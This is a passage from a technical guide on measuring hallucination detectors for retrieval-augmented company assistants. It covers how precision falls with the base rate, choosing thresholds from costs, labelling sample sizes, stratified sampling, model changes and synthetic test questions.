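| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims | 984 | 282 | 1,266 |
| Grounded claims | 1,396 | 13,649 | 15,045 |

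The detector caught 77.7% of the hallucinated claims and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the grounded ones. Because grounded claims outnumbered hallucinated ones by almost twelve to one, most of the flags were false alarms. Of the 2,380 claims flagged, 984 were hallucinated, a precision of 41.3%.

### Why precision falls with the base rate

Let *h* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of grounded claims that the detector flags. Out of *N* claims, *hN* are hallucinated and the detector flags *rhN* of them. The other (1 − *h*)*N* are grounded and it flags *f*(1 − *h*)*N* of those. Precision is the first kind of alarm divided by all alarms, and *N* cancels out:

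precision = *rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

With HalluGuard's error rates held fixed, the formula gives:

| Base rate | Where it occurs | Right alarms per 1,000 claims | False alarms per 1,000 claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | HalluGuard's synthetic training claims | 389 | 46 | 89% |
| 7.8% | RAGTruth claims | 60 | 86 | 41% |
| 2% | A fairly accurate assistant | 16 | 91 | 15% |
| 1.5% | The GPT-5 legal system | 12 | 91 | 11% |

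As the assistant improves, the detector raises fewer correct alarms but about as many false ones, so a larger share of its alarms are false. At these error rates, at least half of the alarms are correct only if the base rate is at least *f* / (*r* + *f*), or 10.7%.

Published results show the same effect. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a detector that judges whole RAGTruth answers. In the best of five training runs, it caught 78.5% of the answers with errors and flagged 10.0% of the clean ones, nearly the same rates as HalluGuard on claims. Its precision was 80.8%, nearly twice HalluGuard's, because 35% of the answers contained an error. In the peer-review test by Lin and colleagues, fewer than 2% of the reviews had an error, and only 7.4% of the alarms were right.

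### From claims to whole answers

An employee reads answers, and each extra claim is another chance of a false alarm. If the detector's mistakes were independent, it would flag a fully grounded answer of five claims with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0928)⁵ = 38.5%.

For an answer of 18 claims, about the average for the GPT-5 legal system, the figure would be 83%.

In practice, a detector's mistakes are probably not independent. A detector that misreads tables will flag several claims in an answer based on a table and none in the next answer. If false alarms always affected either all five claims in an answer or none, the detector would flag only 9.3% of grounded five-claim answers. If no answer had more than one false alarm, it would flag 46%. The claim-level counts are consistent with any rate in between, so a company has to count the flagged answers directly.

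Counting by answer can also make recall look better than it is. If an answer has one hallucinated claim and four grounded ones, then under independence the detector would flag at least one of the five claims 85% of the time, but it would flag the hallucinated one only 78% of the time. In the other 7% of cases, it would flag only grounded claims, and the alarm would point the employee to the wrong sentence.

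### Choosing a threshold from costs

HalluGuard returns a verdict and a justification but no score, so a company cannot easily make it more or less cautious. MiniCheck and many other detectors return a score, and the company sets the threshold for raising an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed hallucinations.

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a missed error about expenses costs €50 on average, and a false alarm costs €2 of someone's time to look up the handbook. If *p* is the probability that a claim is hallucinated, staying silent costs 50*p* on average and raising an alarm costs 2(1 − *p*). An alarm is worth raising when

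*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 2 / 52 ≈ 4%.

A detector's score can rarely be used directly as a probability in this rule. If the detector was trained on a set in which half the answers were hallucinated, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in such a set. At a base rate of 2%, multiplying those odds by 0.02 / 0.98 gives 0.18 to 1, or a probability of about 16%. Even this correction assumes that the assistant's errors get the same scores as the synthetic ones, which earlier sections gave good reason to doubt.

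It is safer to run the detector on labelled answers from the company's own assistant and add up the costs at several thresholds. In this invented example, 20 of 1,000 claims are hallucinated:

| Threshold | Caught | False alarms | Cost if a false alarm costs €2 | Cost if it costs €10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 18 | 200 | €500 | €2,100 |
| 0.50 | 16 | 90 | €380 | €1,100 |
| 0.80 | 12 | 30 | €460 | €700 |
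| 0.95 | 6 | 5 | €710 | €750 |
| No detector | 0 | 0 | €1,000 | €1,000 |

The last column could describe a system that blocks every flagged answer, so that the employee has to phone the personnel department. In that case the best threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.80, and at 0.50 the company would be better off without the detector. The company therefore has to decide how the software responds to an alarm before it chooses a threshold. Twenty errors are also too few to distinguish reliably between thresholds with similar costs. In the €2 column, thresholds 0.50 and 0.80 differ by €80, less than the cost of two misses.

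False alarms can do harm that is hard to quantify. Bergeron and colleagues warn that flagging too many grounded claims may reduce users' trust. Staff who have learned to ignore false alarms will probably ignore correct ones too. Bergeron and colleagues recommend using their detector only alongside human oversight.

A company may prefer to set the threshold by the share of errors it wants to catch. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) did this with detectors that mostly measure how similar an answer is to its source text. The method scores several hundred known hallucinations and sets the threshold so that about 95% of them score above it. New errors from the same source should then exceed it about as often. On answers swapped in from other questions, the detector caught 96% of the errors and raised no false alarms. On RAGTruth it caught 94.5% of the errors but was useless because it also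 flagged 88% of the grounded answers.

These detectors were weak, so the 88% is little guide to how better ones would perform. The thresholds are more relevant to other detectors. The swapped answers needed a threshold of 0.474, while HaluEval's errors needed 0.060. A team that kept the 0.474 threshold for HaluEval would have missed most of the errors, whose average score was 0.33.

### How many answers to label

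Recall is the expensive thing to measure, because only hallucinated claims count towards it. To estimate a recall *r* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a team needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *d*²

hallucinated claims. For a recall near 78% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.172 / 0.01, or about 66. To find them in a random sample, people have to check many more claims:

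| Margin | Hallucinated claims needed | Claims to check at a 7.8% base rate | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 66 | 850 | 3,300 |
| 5 points | 264 | 3,400 | 13,200 |

Estimating precision takes much less labeling. A team can label a random sample of alarms, and 96 are enough for a margin of 10 points whatever the precision is. Estimating the false-alarm rate needs almost no extra labeling, because the 850 claims in the first row include nearly 800 grounded ones, enough to estimate it to within about 2 points.

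These figures are reliable only if the labels are correct. When Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the test labels in TRIVIA+ at random, the measured F1 of their LLM judge fell from 0.694 to 0.609, although the judge had not changed. Having two people check each claim would reduce labeling mistakes but double the cost of labeling.

### Using the detector's scores to save labels

The detector scores most claims in a random sample as safe, and nearly all of those are safe. A team can label fewer of them and correct for the smaller share afterwards. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, worked out the procedure for a similar problem, estimating how many abusive comments a social media filter misses. They sort the comments into bins by classifier score, have people label a random sample from each bin, and weight each result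 by the size of its bin.

Applied to 10,000 claims from a company assistant, with invented numbers:

| Bin | Claims | Labelled | Hallucinated in the sample | Estimated total in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 400 | 60 | 150 |
| Not flagged, higher scores | 2,000 | 400 | 8 | 40 |
| Not flagged, lower scores | 7,000 | 700 | 1 | 10 |

The estimated recall is 150 / (150 + 40 + 10), or 75%. Without the weighting, the team would count 60 caught errors out of 69 and report 87%, which is too high because the team labelled a much larger share of the flagged claims than of the others.

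The margin here is about 13 points. A random sample would need about 2,000 labels to match this, so the method saves a quarter of the labeling. In simulations by Wei and colleagues on 1.7 million comments, the savings ranged from nothing to half, depending on the settings. They recommend bins of equal size and a small pilot sample from each bin to show where further labels would help most. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because people still decide every label.

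The estimate of 10 errors in the last bin is uncertain because it rests on a single erroneous claim. If the reviewers had found three, the estimated recall would drop to 68%. A team that skips this bin because the detector rates its claims as safe will not find the errors the detector misses, such as an omitted €500 limit.

*Low-Shot Validation* (2021) describes a finer version for rare categories, in which each item's chance of being chosen depends on its score. It also notes that many methods meant to reduce labeling need hundreds or thousands of labels before they work.

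### Long documents

One overall recall can hide a group of documents on which the detector does badly. Chen and colleagues split their TRIVIA+ results by document length. The scores are F1:

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000–5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| LLM judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| LLM judge with three worked examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
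| LLM judge with an automatically improved prompt | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 |
| Self-consistency check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Self-consistency check, GPT-4 mini | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 |

(The self-consistency checks generate three more answers to the question and look for disagreement with the first.)

All six methods did worst on the longest documents. The fine-tuned detector and the plain judge scored about the same on short documents, but the judge scored 0.12 higher on those above 5,000 characters (only about 800 words). Some of the drop in scores may come from a lower base rate among the long documents, but the published results do not give that rate. A lower base rate would not explain why the judge's score dropped so much less than the fine-tuned detector's on the same answers.

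Length can also stop a detector from running. When Chen and colleagues tested ReDeEP, which uses a language model's internal activity, it could not process 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers. A company with long contracts or manuals should therefore label a separate sample of answers based on them. If the fine-tuned detector does poorly on that sample, sending only answers of this kind to a judge may be cheaper than replacing the detector.

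### After a change of model or documents

A new answering model first changes the base rate of hallucinations. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives hallucination rates for RAGTruth's question answering. At those rates, a detector with the same error rates as the whole-answer detector described earlier would have a precision of about 89% on the smallest Llama 2's answers and 26% on GPT-4's. A company that upgrades its assistant may therefore find its alarms much less reliable, even though the detector has not changed.

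The detector's ability to rank answers seems to change less. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests one detector on all six RAGTruth models, and its AUROC ranges from 0.858 to 0.934 depending on which model wrote the answers. Leaving a model's answers out of the training data lowered AUROC by only 0.003 on average. But the errors of newer, stronger models may be harder to find. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tests detectors on factual answers written without documents. The detectors worked across models, but every one did better on the output of smaller models than on the output of larger ones.

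Changing the documents or the task looks riskier. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports near-random performance when detectors are tested on data unlike their training data, even when both sets contain similar questions. These detectors use a model's internal activity, and those that use only the text may generalize better. Still, a company that adds its legal contracts to an assistant built for travel expenses should not assume that its earlier recall estimate also applies to questions about the contracts.

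Between tests, the share of claims flagged each week gives an early warning that needs no labels. A team that knows *r* and *f* can also estimate the true rate of hallucination from it:

true rate = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

HalluGuard flagged 14.6% of the RAGTruth claims, which the formula converts back to a hallucination rate of 7.8%. If it flagged 20%, the estimated rate would be 15.7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction for LLM judges, and recommends measuring both error rates on answers that people have also labelled.

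The estimate depends on the error rates used in it, and these can change with the answering model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judge mark answers from two models as right or wrong. On biology, the denominator, *r* − *f*, was 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 for Gemma 3, while on mathematics the two values were nearly equal, at 0.67 and 0.64. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates produced a confident but wrong ranking in one subject, with the weaker model ahead. These were exam questions, and nobody has run the same test on a company assistant. The remedy is to measure the error rates again after a change of model, before using the formula.

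The flagged share can also fall while errors continue. If a new model stops inventing payment dates but starts leaving out conditions, a detector that misses omissions will raise fewer alarms. Only labels on unflagged claims would reveal this, so each change of model or documents calls for another sample from the lower bins as well as from the alarms.

### Testing with synthetic questions

A company that has not launched its assistant has no real answers to label. It can have a language model write questions from its documents, then ask the assistant those questions. The resulting errors are natural, but the questions determine which errors can occur.

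van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared synthetic questions with human ones on four collections. Two came from internal assistants at the software company Pega, with 94 and 99 questions that users had really asked. The researchers ranked several versions of a question-answering system on each set of questions and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

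When the versions differed only in how much text the search returned, the rankings mostly agreed. The average τ was 0.84 on one measure of word overlap with the reference answer and 0.67 on another. Four versions make six pairs, so one swapped pair would give a τ of 0.67. When the versions used different answering models, agreement was erratic and sometimes negative, including on faithfulness to the documents, the measure closest to hallucination. Synthetic questions may therefore help a team choose search settings, but they are a poor basis for deciding which model hallucinates least. The study did not rank detectors.

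One reason for the disagreement may be that real questions are vaguer than synthetic ones. For *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) collected 322 questions from students for a university assistant and had Google's NotebookLM write 1,851 more from the same pages. The students' questions, such as "Timetable?", averaged 6.8 words, and the synthetic ones averaged 15.7. The search returned the right page in its top five results for 82% to 90% of the synthetic questions, but for only 53% to 55% of the real questions that had a right page.

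Of the students' questions, 49% had no page in the documents that answered them, because they needed live data or personal details or were too ambiguous to match to one document. Every synthetic question had an answer in the documents, because the model wrote the questions from them. A test that used only synthetic questions would therefore miss cases where the system answers without evidence, a common error in the field test by Cho and colleagues.

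The bias can run in either direction. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) found that synthetic questions made ordinary search at the Danish national encyclopedia look worse than it was. Based on the synthetic questions, over 90% of queries would need a language model's help to find a source, but only 27.8% of real queries did. A company therefore cannot correct the hallucination rate on synthetic questions by a standard amount.

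More varied questions solve part of the problem. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) presents DataMorgana, a tool that lets a team describe types of user and question and set the share of each. For example, a team could ask for 40% short keyword searches from new employees. On a collection of medical papers, the tool's 2,019 questions opened with 1,248 different grammatical patterns, compared with 573 for a plain prompt. *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to two private collections from government assistants.

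The first of these papers measured variety but not realism, on the grounds that current models already write plausible individual questions. Its instructions also require every question to be about facts in a document, so unanswerable questions are still missing. The team also has to know what shares to ask for. Kucia and Gawlik suggest collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch, which needs no formal labelling. These could supply the shares and some questions the documents do not answer. However, they are too few to measure recall, because even if a fifth of the answers contained a hallucination, 100 questions would yield only about 20 such answers.
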